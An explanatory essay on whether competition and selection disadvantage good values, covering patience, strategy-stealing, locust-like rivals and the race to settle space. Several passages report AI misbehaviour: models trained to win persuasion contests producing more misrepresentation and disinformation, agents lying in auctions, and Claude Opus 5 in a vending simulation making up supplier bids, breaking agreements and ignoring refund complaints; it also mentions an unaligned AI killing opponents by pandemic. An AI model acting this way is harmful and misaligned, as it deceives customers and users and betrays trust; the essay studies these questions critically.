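If selection rewards saving, it might favour people who want to do good in the distant future. Paul Christiano argues in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that anyone who cares about the future, for whatever reason, has cause to survive and gather resources first. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and a rival who wants to fill it with copies of himself will both gather resources now and spend them later. If the first began by making people happy, the rival would expand unchecked. Christiano therefore rejects the usual picture in which competition gradually removes empathy. Carl Shulman had made a similar argument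 about space settlement in 2012.

Selection acts on the percentage point or two that each of the two owners spends every year, regardless of what the money buys. The people who spend least today are those whose aims lie furthest in the future. Christiano concludes that selection favours patience, and that wishes about what happens to oneself will eventually lose out to wishes about what the world is like over the longest timescales. If selection works efficiently, the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then.

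Christiano gives two reasons why history doesn't look like this. Animals, including humans, mostly don't choose actions by reasoning back from a distant outcome, and human children are very imperfect copies of their parents' values. Foundations also struggle to preserve their values, because they can grow only by hiring people, whose own values gradually pull the foundation back towards what everyone else wants. Christiano expects machine intelligence to change this by letting one generation determine the next one's values directly.

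The argument also needs a premise about what patient people want, because patience isn't the same as goodness. Christiano expects that a mixture of humanity's long-term wishes, after successful bargaining, would be perhaps ten times worse than his own values, in his own judgment, and probably not a thousand times worse. He admits that he isn't well equipped to judge and that the people he knows may be unrepresentative.

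*Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of his post, challenges this premise by adding fanatics, who also care intensely about the distant future. In its model, people who share Christiano's values start at 1 per cent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, while a fanatical group starts at 0.2 per cent and spreads at 1.8. Everyone else spreads at 1. The people with good values rise to just over a fifth of the population, then decline as the fanatics overtake them. The critique concedes that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster indefinitely, but argues that it is just as implausible that people with good values would always spread faster than every such group. The numbers are invented, so the model doesn't predict who would win, but it shows that people with good values could outgrow the impatient and still lose ground to fanatics.

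Brian Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, accepts part of Christiano's case. He thinks altruists who plan for the far future may well remain competitive, so selection needn't eliminate altruism. But he expects altruism to remain a minority value, because many corporations, states and rich people plan just as carefully for other ends. He doesn't see how caring about events a million years away would help anyone displace the people who now influence governments. He argues that even an early focus on AI would give altruists little advantage, because rich egoists will also invest in AI companies.

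Under the selection equation, part of this disagreement may be about time. If one planner accepts growth a tenth of a percentage point a year slower than a more patient planner's, the patient one is ahead by only 2.7 to 1 after 1,000 years but by 22,000 to 1 after 10,000. Tomasik could be right about the coming centuries and Christiano about what follows, if nothing interrupts the process.

Tomasik also objects that egoists who expect to live for billions of years, or expect their children to, have as much reason to save as any altruist. This objection does not weaken with time. Christiano's argument relies on selfish people having shorter horizons than altruists, and very long lives would remove that difference. The difference would also disappear for AI systems that wanted to preserve themselves.

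The argument also doesn't apply to most of the kindness that exists today. People usually help others because they see someone suffering and want it to stop, so they spend now instead of saving. Tomasik expects selection to remove much of this altruism. He thinks cooperation among the powerful will persist because it helps those who practise it, but he is unsure about compassion for beings with nothing to offer in return, such as animals. An altruist who saves everything for the year 3000 also helps no one before then, and many people would hesitate to call that a success for altruism.

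Tomasik himself expects the balance between egoists and altruists to stay roughly as it is among today's elites, because he distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change. His caution seems reasonable, since even the economists' theorem fails under many conditions. But today's elites have not spent thousands of years under steady selection, so we can infer little from their mix of motives about what such selection would do.

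### How means become ends

Selection can also change what people want. Suppose a founder leaves her family a fortune, with instructions to let it grow and then build hospitals. In each generation, some heirs build their hospitals and leave little behind. Others find a reason to wait, and they pass on larger fortunes and probably some of the attitudes that made them wait. After enough generations, most of the money belongs to people who like accumulating it for its own sake, even though nobody had to reject the founder's aim.

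Similarly, *On Evolved Values*, an essay on Robin Hanson's blog, argues that biological selection favours creatures that behave as though they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants, at least in the environments where they evolved. They don't need to want descendants. An animal that enjoys food and sex and is attached to its young, each for its own sake, will behave in much the same way. Christiano sees the same pattern in organisations. Those that value expansion in itself expand aggressively, while those that expand for the sake of another goal struggle to do so without compromising that goal.

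Religious rules about having children are a clear human example. Tomasik contrasts Catholicism, which prohibits birth control, with the Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade procreation. The Shakers therefore depended entirely on converts, and hardly any remain. But he thinks the evolutionary pressure on most human values today is fairly weak, and values still change a great deal for other reasons. A future with alien values would therefore not prove that competition had produced them.

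The story of the founder depends on heirs who can reinterpret her wishes. If she could instead leave the fortune to an AI system that kept her aim exactly, saving would remain only a means to that aim. But the system would eventually have to spend the money on hospitals, and funds that spent later or never would then own a larger share of the remaining wealth. She might not mind, since she wanted hospitals. But anyone who also wants lasting influence has a reason to keep postponing the spending, and if they always postpone it, they do no more good than a miser.

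### When growth reaches physical limits

Limits to growth may eventually determine when owners stop saving. Even the slower owner in the first example became 11 trillion times richer in 1,000 years, which is hard to imagine on the resources of one planet. Assadi points out that if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop rising. Population could keep growing and push incomes down to subsistence. If total output stays fixed and the population grows by 1 per cent a year, income per person will fall from 100 times subsistence to subsistence in about 460 years.

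On this view, the modern era is a short interlude between two long periods of scarcity. According to Tomasik, Hanson calls it the "dream time" because people's impulses can shape the future even though they are poorly adapted to survival. Someone with a large surplus can spend 2 points instead of 1, or give the money away, but for someone at the edge of survival, any value that takes resources to act on is dangerous.

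While total resources are growing, an owner can lose almost all of their share and still become very rich, but once the total reaches its limit, one owner can gain only if another loses resources. If the one-point gap continued for 1,000 years, an owner who began with half of everything would end with 0.005 per cent of it.

Even without growth, the gap could continue through lending. Blume and Easley's theorem assumes an economy with bounded total resources, and Anna still lost everything there by selling her future income to Ben. But this requires someone to enforce her debts, possibly against her descendants. If each owner instead held land or a star that yielded a fixed amount every year and could not be sold or seized, an impatient owner could consume the whole yield and have just as much the next year. An altruist could likewise spend the whole yield on other people without ending up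 with a smaller share, since there would be nothing left to reinvest in. This arrangement would be hard to maintain if some owners let their populations grow, because their hungry descendants would have a strong reason to take what the others were giving away.

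## Whether good values carry a built-in disadvantage

An altruist who gives everything away each year will become poorer relative to a neighbour who saves, but the altruist can save too. More generally, people with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain power. If copying always works, good values have no built-in disadvantage. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gave this idea its name, and much of Carlsmith's talk covers the ways it could fail.

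### Where the assumption comes from

The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, where both players have the same moves and an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a sure way to win. The first player could then make any opening move, pretend to be the second player and use the same method. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no sure way to win. The proof doesn't show how the first player should play.

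Christiano's version is about the whole world, where many players act at once, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. He compares an unaligned AI system with a group of humans of similar size. He assumes that for any strategy the system could use to influence the long-run future, the humans have a comparable one that gives them about as much flexible influence, which they can decide how to use later. Carlsmith extends this assumption from humans and unaligned AI to good values and any other values.

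Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* provides the mathematical support. She studies games in which players divide a fixed total under rules that treat them all alike. Suppose 75 players out of 100 have good values and the other 25 work against them. The 75 can split into three groups of 25, each of which copies the opponents' method. The rules treat the four groups alike, so each can expect a quarter of the total, which gives the good side 75 per cent in expectation.

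Taylor's theorem doesn't protect minorities. In one of her games, the whole total goes to the players who name the most popular number. A majority can secretly agree on a random number between one and a million, and everyone else will get almost nothing. Even a majority may get less than its share. With 60 players against 40, the theorem guarantees the larger side only half, and a reader of her post pointed out that in some games a majority can't do better than the guarantee. The result is reassuring mainly if good values start out well ahead.

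Taylor also points out that the best way to gain resources depends on where someone is, so a country without oil can't copy one that got rich by selling it. The good side has to work out what the rival's method would mean in its own circumstances, and she leaves open how it could do that.

### Acting alike until the end

Carlsmith illustrates the assumption with a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and a paperclip maximiser, a stock example of a powerful AI system with a pointless goal. If both start with 100 factories, both have reason to build more, defend them and make useful deals. They differ only at the end, when the utilitarian uses the factories to make people happy and the maximiser uses them to make paperclips.

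This example depends on instrumental convergence, the thesis that a few intermediate goals, such as power, help with a wide range of final goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the common argument that AI systems will therefore seek power over humans, and treats it as open to challenge in many ways. The paper separately states the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue the same few things. The example requires only that power would help the utilitarian and that the utilitarian is willing to pursue it, so it doesn't depend on this second claim.

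Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. For example, aligned AI systems might be harder to build, or weaker, than unaligned ones. An unaligned system could start a pandemic or famine that killed its human opponents but left it unharmed. Humans may also be worse at coordinating, and often don't know what they want in the long run. In the comments under the essay, he added that even after researchers understand alignment, people might hand resources to some unaligned system because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

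Wei Dai, who argued with Christiano in those comments, thought human error was a deeper problem. An AI system that follows its owner's wishes will also carry out the owner's mistakes, and an unaligned rival can take advantage of them. Christiano replied that the owner wouldn't have to choose the strategy, and could tell the system to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" rather than to start a car company. This would avoid many mistakes, but only for owners willing to let an AI system gather power on their behalf with very little direction. A cautious owner might reasonably refuse, and would then be at a disadvantage.

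Dai also suggested treating the assumption as a goal to work towards, and Christiano said he would welcome a better name for that goal. Dai's suggestion seems to me the most useful way to read the list of exceptions, since researchers could remove some of them.

### Locust-like values

Carlsmith's clearest exception is a rival with locust-like values, which arrives in a new galaxy and burns it as fast as possible to reach the next one slightly sooner. A paperclip maximiser could do the same, but it would have little left to make paperclips from. The locust-like rival loses nothing it cares about, because it wanted to burn the galaxy anyway. The good side can copy this strategy only by destroying what it was competing for.

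Two rivals who both want to use resources, such as a utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser, can agree not to waste them. Suppose they are racing across a continent with 100 oil fields, each holding 100 units of fuel. Travelling at full speed burns 90 units from each field, and anyone who slows down alone arrives too late to claim any. If both race, each gets 50 fields and ends up with 500 units of fuel. If both go slowly, each ends up with 5,000, so a deal would make them both ten times better off.

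Now suppose the utilitarian's rival values each unit burned in the race at 1 and each unit saved at half. Racing is worth 4,750 to this rival, with 4,500 from the fuel it burns and 250 from the fuel it saves. To match that, the utilitarian would have to offer it 9,500 of the 10,000 units. That would leave the utilitarian with 500, the same as from racing, so it would gain nothing from a deal. If the rival valued saved fuel at less than half, any offer it would accept would leave the utilitarian worse off than racing.

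Someone at the talk pointed out that real rivals would probably be only partly like locusts. If the rival valued saved fuel at 0.8, it would accept 6,125 units, and the utilitarian would keep 3,875. That is much better than 500, but the rival would have more fuel than the utilitarian for the next contest. Carlsmith replied that competition would still push such rivals towards wanting power for its own sake, so the case for limiting competition still applies.

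Carlsmith also came to regret the word "locust", because it makes these agents sound like pests, and suggested "power maximizer" as a replacement. "Locust" may also suggest something mindless. Carlsmith accepts that a simple replicator could spread like a blight, but he expects lasting success against clever opponents to take intelligence. He worries most about superintelligent agents with these values, because the good side couldn't rely on outsmarting them.

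### What scruples cost

Moral rules can be a handicap even against an ordinary rival. The parent in the earlier example refuses to lie or threaten to get ahead, so if a lie would win a contract, the neighbour can tell it and the parent can't. Philosophers call such rules deontological constraints, which forbid certain acts even when those acts would lead to better results. How much of a disadvantage they create depends on how often breaking them helps, and some recent experiments with AI systems offer limited evidence on this.

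In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Another model played an audience of 20 characters, who compared two messages and chose one. In one version of the sales task, the trained Llama beat the untrained version about 56 per cent of the time, while the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. Human judges preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. On social media, Qwen won up to 57.5 per cent of the time, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

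These results show that training a model to win can make it less honest, but they don't show how much staying honest would reduce its chance of winning. The falsehoods may have been a side effect of training rather than the reason the messages won. Llama won more often on social media after training, yet its rate of disinformation fell from 7.8 to as low as 5.5 per cent. A better test would train one model to win by any means, train another just as hard with every false message removed, and compare how often each wins.

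Lying more doesn't always help, either. *Evolving Deception* (2026) tested AI agents that bid against one another. High-performing models without extended reasoning won 80 per cent of the time when their instructions didn't mention deception, but only 66 per cent when the instructions allowed it and they lied more. The models also lied when the instructions didn't mention deception, so the result is evidence that moderate lying beats constant lying, but it doesn't show that honesty wins.

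A business simulation by Andon Labs leaves the same question open. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 after a simulated year of running vending machines. During the run, it made up supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The result doesn't show whether it would have earned more or less by behaving honestly. The simulation lasted only a year, so a bad reputation had little time to hurt its business. As with the arms treaty, honesty is more likely to be an advantage when victims notice the cheating and can respond.

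### One-off costs and recurring costs

The selection equation suggests that Carlsmith's other handicaps are likely to matter most if they take the same share of a group's resources every year. A handicap of this kind slows the group's growth, so the gap with its rivals keeps widening, while a one-off loss reduces its resources only once.

Stopping to reflect may be a one-time setback. Suppose a fish farming company stops expanding for ten years to find out whether fish suffer, while a rival keeps growing at 4 per cent a year. The rival ends up about one and a half times as large, but if both then grow at the same rate, the ratio stays the same. Carlsmith worries that the careless rival can win even if it is making a mistake by its own standards, in that its owners would be horrified if they looked into the question. The disadvantage becomes much worse if the careful company stops to study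 every new method, or if whoever expands first can keep the best sites for good.

Protecting vulnerable humans may also become more affordable as a civilisation gets richer. People need food, clean air and protection from disease, which a rival made up only of machines doesn't have to provide. If the population stays the same, meeting these needs takes a smaller share of income as wealth grows. But a rival that could release a deadly pathogen might demand half of everything the good side owned, and could demand more as the good side got richer.

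Some agents also don't mind if their successors want something different, so they spend nothing on preventing value drift. Suppose two people leave their fortunes to AI managers, and one owner spends 1 per cent of her fortune every year making sure each new manager shares her aims. If everything else is equal, after 1,000 years she will have almost none of their combined wealth, like the less frugal owner in the earlier example. The other owner doesn't really win, though, because his managers may no longer want what he wanted. Checking could also cost much less than 1 per cent a year, since it is easy to confirm that two pieces of software are identical. Checking is harder if the managers keep learning, because she then has to decide which changes to allow.

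A strategy can also cause suffering that only one side counts as a loss. Suppose forced labour would produce 20 extra units of output each year and cause misery that a utilitarian counts as a loss of 30. The utilitarian has no absolute rule against forced labour, but counts it as a net loss of 10, while the paperclip maximiser counts a gain of 20. If the utilitarian refuses to use it, the rival pulls ahead. Copying the rival would keep the two equally powerful, but the added misery would make the result worse by the utilitarian's standard.

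Carlsmith applies this point to politics. Liberal societies have competed well over the past hundred years or so, which people often find reassuring. He thinks that record is too little evidence about all the political systems that could exist, some of which might be both crueller and stronger.

Finally, some values may be easier to spread than others. Suppose one movement asks its members to help strangers, and another promises them revenge on their enemies. If revenge attracts more people, the first movement can copy the second one's advertising methods but not its message. This handicap can compound, because new members recruit others. In El and Zou's election task, a trained Llama won about 55 per cent of contests against the untrained version, while the share of its messages containing populist rhetoric rose from 23 to 25 per cent. This is weak evidence that some values spread more easily,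 because the change was small and the voters were simulated.

### Who gets to choose the rival

A questioner at the talk objected that many of these handicaps could also apply to bad agents, who can have rules they won't break or fragile things to protect. A dictator who trusts only his relatives, for instance, has to pass over better generals. Carlsmith agreed that his argument was "a little cheat-sy", because he could search through every possible value system and pick one with an advantage over good values. It would be surprising if no such system existed. The locust-like rival is an extreme case, since Carlsmith imagined an agent that wants, for its own sake, what everyone else would agree to avoid.

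He saw this as a reason for hope, because real competition won't include every possible rival and may never produce the dangerous one. But he thought the objection was weaker for moral constraints and political systems. There, any rival willing to be ruthless might put the good side at a disadvantage, not just one peculiar opponent.

Another questioner thought the assumption was obviously false, because an agent that only wanted to solve an enormously difficult computing problem would act very differently from most others. In reply, Carlsmith suggested starting with one's own values and asking whether they have particular disadvantages, rather than assuming that all values are equally competitive. The assumption is more plausible for people who judge actions only by their results, and he pointed out that it came from thinkers in roughly that tradition.

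Carlsmith also doubts that there is a single ranking of competitiveness. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. There can also be loops, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. So whether good values are at a disadvantage may depend on the contest, and a rival that wins one contest may lose another. This makes it harder to predict that one set of values will take over everything. But good values could still lose the contests that matter most, or every member of a loop could be bad.

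### If every AI system is aligned

Suppose every AI system does what its owner wants, and aligned systems are as cheap and capable as any others. Then alignment itself is no longer a handicap. Human frailty also becomes less of a disadvantage, because every owner is human and needs to stay alive. Some disadvantage remains, because a tyrant who cares only about his own household has far fewer people to protect than a government that cares about everyone.

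The disadvantages of honesty, compassion and reflection remain, because they come from the owners' values. An honest owner's system won't tell the lies that a ruthless owner's system would. Alignment could even widen the gap, since a ruthless employer today depends on staff who sometimes refuse to do terrible things. Differences in persuasion and in concern about value drift can also remain. People already differ in all these ways, so these disadvantages don't depend on a new kind of rival.

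Locust-like rivals, by contrast, would first have to emerge. Someone who wants growth for its own sake might build AI systems to pursue it, or selection might gradually turn a means into an end, as it did with the founder's heirs. Carlsmith thinks forces of this kind may already be at work, and mentions the philosopher Nick Land's view that capitalism already tends towards power for its own sake.

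An audience member suggested allowing every kind of value except locust-like ones. Carlsmith said this would help if the other failures turned out to be minor, but that someone would have to examine each of them first. If one power ruled alone, it could enforce such a ban, and its scruples wouldn't put it at a competitive disadvantage because it would have no outside rivals. In a multipolar world, the other powers would have to stop a locust-like rival before it grew strong enough to resist them, since they couldn't count on making a deal with it later.

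## The race to settle space

Nearly everything our descendants could ever own lies outside the solar system, and nobody owns it yet. Carlsmith imagines a locust-like rival that burns one galaxy to reach the next a little sooner. Whether this would give the rival an advantage is partly a question of physics, because it depends on how many resources extra speed requires and how hard it is to take a star from someone who already holds it.

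### Hanson's model of the frontier

Hanson describes a seed as a craft that flies to an "oasis", such as a star, and grows into a colony that launches seeds of its own. He assumes that each oasis goes to whoever lands first, because nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis when the claimants are travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving, that settlers differ in what they want, and that they have competed for long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

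The most important quantity in the model is G, the number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver safely to the next group of oases:

G = R(T − x/v) / (C × A)

Here x is the distance of each flight, v is its speed, and T is the time from one landing to the next, so T − x/v is how long a colony grows before it launches anything. R is the amount of resources it has gathered by then, minus what its launching equipment requires. C is the amount of resources each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds that have to set out for one to survive the flight. Faster and tougher seeds require more resources, and fewer seeds survive longer flights.

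A lineage of settlers advances at an average speed of x/T. Under Hanson's condition, settlers at the front maximize x/T while keeping G at 1 or more. They would die out if G stayed below 1, and if G were well above 1, some could pull ahead by launching sooner, though they would have fewer surviving offspring.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose every flight covers 100 light years at half the speed of light, which takes 200 years, and one seed in 100 survives. A colony that grows for 100 years before launching can send 1,000 seeds, so ten survive, and its lineage advances 100 light years every 300 years. A colony that launches after 60 years can send only 100 seeds, so one survives, but its lineage advances 100 light years every 260 years. After a million years, the lineage that launches sooner is about 51,000 light years ahead.

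So at the front G is 1, and on average only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony. Toughness becomes enormously valuable. If one plain seed in a trillion would survive a flight, a seed twice as tough, which faces half the danger along the whole route, would have odds of one in a million. Doubling the toughness again would raise the odds to one in a thousand. A colony would therefore spend up to a million times as many resources on a seed twice as tough as a plain one.

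Behind the front, settlers also have to worry about finding an oasis occupied. Hanson describes their choices with a second equation:

U(here, now) = the highest possible value of G × Q × U(there, later)

U is the value of landing at a given place and time, and Q is the chance that the target is still empty. A third equation counts arriving seeds and tracks how quickly the oases fill up. In the second equation, a landing has value only because of the landings it leads to, so settlers who fall behind try to catch up instead of stopping to build lasting civilisations. They are also infinitely patient about any investment whose returns keep pace with the front. Selection favours patience here too, as Christiano expects, but the patient settlers invest in moving on.

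Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. Settlers in a hurry would leave resources that take too long to exploit, such as most of a star's light. His model therefore predicts large amounts of unused matter behind the front, which slower settlers might use. He doesn't estimate what fraction of all resources the first wave would destroy, although his title has led many readers to assume that it would destroy most of them.

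### When settlers could still coordinate

The 1998 model leaves out large-scale coordination. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson considers what it would take to keep control of the frontier. At one extreme, a stable central government would keep all settlers' personalities nearly the same for a million years, and each settler would prevent their neighbours, descendants and future selves from straying. Settlement would then be slow if all the settlers wanted it to be.

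He thinks the "crucial era" for this begins when competitive interstellar settlement first becomes possible. As long as the economy near Earth is growing or innovating quickly, a group that breaks away gains little, because a richer and more advanced expedition can overrun it later. When growth at the centre slows, such reprisals become harder. Once enough settlers with different aims are moving away fast enough, threats and rewards from the centre no longer affect what they do.

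A single ruling power could therefore prevent the race, but only if it was in control before the first independent launches and kept control of whatever it launched. Keeping control would be difficult if the settlers were free to change their minds on the way, and easier if they were AI systems whose goals stayed fixed. Hanson doesn't expect human crews, and thinks a seed might carry a single mind or the information for building trillions of them.

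Hanson also describes a form of coordination that competition might encourage. Settlers could form a "thread", a corridor of colonies stretching back from the front, whose members keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. Threads that worked well would gradually take over more of the front. This cooperation would reduce waste within each thread, but the threads would still race one another.

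The region behind the front needn't be dead, either. If departing colonists leave a few people behind, those people can develop the oasis and later resettle its neighbours. Competition selects only weakly against leaving them, because it takes a tiny fraction of the colony's resources. Hanson says the character of these settled regions could be fairly arbitrary. Since most of the settled universe will eventually lie far behind the front, this weakens the pessimistic conclusion considerably. Good values might survive across most of it if the colonists who passed through made a habit of leaving a few people behind.

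Hanson offers the chapter as a forecast and says he is neither praising nor criticising the world it describes. He thinks frontier settlers could find value and happiness in their hard lives. He claims only that his assumptions have at least a 5 per cent chance of applying well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

### What extra speed costs

Hanson leaves the cost of speed as an unspecified function, but special relativity gives a minimum. Accelerating a craft of mass m to speed v takes at least this much energy:

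E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Here c is the speed of light, and mc² is the energy released by converting the craft's whole mass. The table leaves out the expansion of the universe, which would make the longer journeys slower.

| Speed | Energy, as a multiple of mc² | Time to cross a billion light years | Time saved over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 1.3 | 1,111 million years | |
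| 0.99c | 6.1 | 1,010 million years | 101 million years |
| 0.999c | 21.4 | 1,001 million years | 9.1 million years |
| 0.9999c | 69.7 | 1,000.1 million years | 0.9 million years |

Over a billion light-years, travelling at 0.999c instead of 0.99c takes about 3.5 times the energy and saves about 9 million years. Someone who expects a wasteful race can point out that this is enough to win a galaxy if the first to arrive keeps it, and that the slower side then has the same reason to try 0.9999c. Someone who doubts it can reply that each extra nine takes over three times as much energy and saves only a tenth as much time. The total energy is also small compared with what the winner gains. A 10-tonne craft at 0.999c needs the energy in about 214 tonnes of matter, and the Sun contains roughly 2 × 10²⁷ tonnes.

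These figures cover only the launch. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, adds the fuel that a craft must carry in order to stop. By his formula, even with a perfect rocket, the craft's mass at launch must be about 14 times that of its payload at 0.99c and 45 times at 0.999c. With braking included, travelling at 0.999c takes about 11 times as much energy as travelling at 0.99c, rather than 3.5 times. On very long journeys, the expansion of the universe would help slow the craft, but it would also delay its arrival.

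Speed also brings dangers that more fuel can't remove. Interstellar gas hits a fast craft like a particle beam, and Sandberg calculates that a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at a γ of about 12, or roughly 0.997c. A long, thin craft could go faster. But craft made of ordinary matter have some practical speed limit, and once every rival reaches it, none of them gains by burning more fuel for speed.

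Sandberg concludes that a very fast expansion would need only a tiny amount of fuel compared with the space it could reach. He makes an exception for rivals already at the speed limit, who might send huge numbers of extra probes as "lottery tickets", hoping that one arrives first. He also warns about conflict at the start. If computation becomes much more efficient as the universe cools, using resources too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰, and settlers who have lost contact can't agree on rules to prevent this.

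His analysis also applies to the worry that careful civilisations lose to careless ones. Over a billion light years, a civilisation that spent up to 9 million years learning to travel at 0.999c would beat a rival that left immediately at 0.99c, which leaves plenty of time for reflection. Over 1,000 light years, however, the same improvement makes up for a delay of only nine years, so the careless rival would take the nearby stars.

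Nearby stars matter because they supply fuel for later journeys. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources flies straight to a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. A second group can reach only 0.55c and would take 361 years if it also flew straight there. But if it first gathers resources near home, it can arrive after 214 years. It loses the race if it gathers for less than 7 years, which doesn't provide enough fuel, or for more than 40, which gives the first group too long a start.

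Sandberg calls this a serious mistake by the first group, which could have sent faster probes to the same nearby stars. Between rivals with equally good technology who can see each other's plans, he expects the one with more resources to win. The contest might then be over before anyone leaves the solar system. One reader of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* wrote that the first power to start a Dyson swarm, a vast fleet of collectors around the Sun, would have a high chance of a decisive advantage unless advanced AI had already decided the contest, and that this was probably only 10 to 35 years away. Another reader wasn't sure that settling the solar system would add to an early leader's existing advantage.

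### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012 Carl Shulman imagined two civilisations that start expanding from nearby places at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into many people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the two would do almost equally well, because the Eudaimonians can also travel at nearly full speed and put off creating happy people until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies.

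The Eudaimonians' only disadvantage during the journey is that each probe must carry instructions for what to do at the end. Shulman supposes that a probe already carries enormous amounts of software and astronomical data, and that the instructions add perhaps one part in a billion to this total. Since most of a probe's mass is not data storage, he suggests that they might slow it by only one part in a trillion. In the time the Locusts travel 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would travel 9,999,999,999.99, so at close to the speed of light they would arrive about four days later.

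These numbers are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on how small they are. Shulman expects meteorite impacts and the uneven spacing of stars to matter far more than a delay of four days. If the penalty were one part in a million, the delay would be about 10,000 years, and the Locusts might win many galaxies. But it is hard to see why a few extra instructions would slow a probe that much.

The argument also depends on the race ending. If an endless number of galaxies stayed within reach, faster probes would eventually surround slower ones and take nearly everything beyond them, however small the slower probes' handicap. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. Shulman puts the limit at a few billion light years, so selection has only a limited time to act.

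Selection also needs variation, and Shulman expects little of it because computers can compare redundant copies and correct the differences, whereas animals pass on copying errors to their young. Hanson commented that the strategy would work for a group that controlled a large part of the initial frontier, but would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. His case is therefore stronger if reliable AI systems settle space than if humans do, because thousands of generations of humans would each have to resist stopping early.

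Shulman accepts that the Eudaimonians would also burn some resources for speed, as long as this left them more to turn into good lives. But the reason to burn gets weaker as the accessible universe fills up, and it disappears at the last stars anyone can reach. Half the volume of a sphere lies in the outer fifth of its radius, so much of the accessible universe is near that limit, where the reason to burn is weakest. Shulman shows that good values could keep their share, but half of a universe that the racers had mostly burned would be worth much less than half of an intact one.

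### How much the race would burn

Wei Dai returned to this question in 2026 in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. He thinks settling space is closer to a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone overuses what nobody owns, than to dividing a fixed total. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed. His best guess was that settlers could send a huge number of probes at nearly top speed using a very small fraction of their resources, so using more wouldn't help. He described this as a "cached view" that he hadn't looked into seriously.

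Dai replied with a language model's argument that racers would have to turn almost all the matter around them into propulsion. Another participant objected that the argument wasn't quantitative enough, and that once ships travel at 0.999... of light speed, adding another nine would bring no meaningful advantage. Dai accepted that this seemed right about speed, but suggested that racers could still gain by sending more colony ships and warships.

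In his simple model, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. They can burn some of what they own, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to how much each burned. Each does best by burning half of its original holding. They then split the second galaxy equally and end up with three quarters of a galaxy each, when they could have had a whole one each by agreeing not to race.

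The loss in this model depends on the number of players and the size of the prize. If ten players each own a tenth of the first galaxy, they burn 90 per cent of it. If two players compete for ten new galaxies instead of one, they burn the whole of the first, but this is only an eleventh of the total. They might then burn each new galaxy to win the next, which is much closer to what Hanson describes.

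The model also assumes that a player who burns more resources always gets more, which Greenblatt doubts. If a few probes per star are already travelling at the speed limit, another million tonnes of fuel may not change who arrives first. Escort ships could still matter if the rivals fight on arrival, so whether burning more helps depends partly on how easily settlers can defend a new colony.

The philosopher Toby Ord joined the exchange and said he used to think Hanson was probably right, but had lowered his confidence to about 30 per cent after looking into it. He pointed out that Hanson's papers are compatible with losing less than a millionth of the total. Settlers might, for example, use up only the starlight emitted during the race. The Sun converts about 4 million tonnes of its mass into light every second, but over 100,000 years, roughly the time light takes to cross our galaxy, that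 is only 7 billionths of its mass. Ord doubts that anyone could quickly consume the energy a star would otherwise release over billions of years.

Ord also thinks settlers could probably reach every star in the galaxy in one or two hops. This seems to me the most serious objection to Hanson's argument, because his selection effect needs many generations of settlers. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that a star-spanning civilisation could launch a mission to settle the whole reachable universe with modest energy and resources. Ord thinks repeated selection is somewhat more of a problem between galaxies, where travellers may need more stops. He still considers an extremely wasteful race plausible, and says nobody has strong arguments either way.

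### Holding what you have settled

Settlers also need to keep what they reach. Many writers expect defence dominance in space, a state of technology in which holding resources takes far less effort than seizing them. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed colony could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need, because the invader has to bring everything across light years while the defender has a whole star system to draw on.

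The argument that invasion takes too many resources is strongest against a fast invasion. The energy and braking formulas above imply that delivering one tonne at 0.99c takes the energy in about 86 tonnes of matter, while delivering it at a tenth of the speed of light takes the energy in less than 6 kilograms. A patient invader could therefore send an army with relatively little energy, but the army would take 1,000 years to cross 100 light years, and defenders who saw it coming could use that time to prepare.

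Sandberg adds that defenders could destroy their own resources before an invader took them. An invader who only wants resources would lose whatever it spent on the attack, so it would have no reason to attack. The threat doesn't deter a rival who mainly wants the defenders gone, and it requires defenders who are willing to carry it out.

In the comments on Carlsmith's talk, one reader, apparently Greenblatt, put the chance that space combat favours defence at perhaps 80 per cent. He estimated that letting locust-like rivals compete freely would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. These are one person's estimates, supported by a brief argument about distance and the resources required. He seems to have reached the second figure by assuming that locusts ruin nearly everything if attackers have the advantage and hardly anything if defenders do. But strong defences wouldn't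 prevent a race for unclaimed stars, and could intensify it, because whoever reached a star first could expect to keep it indefinitely.

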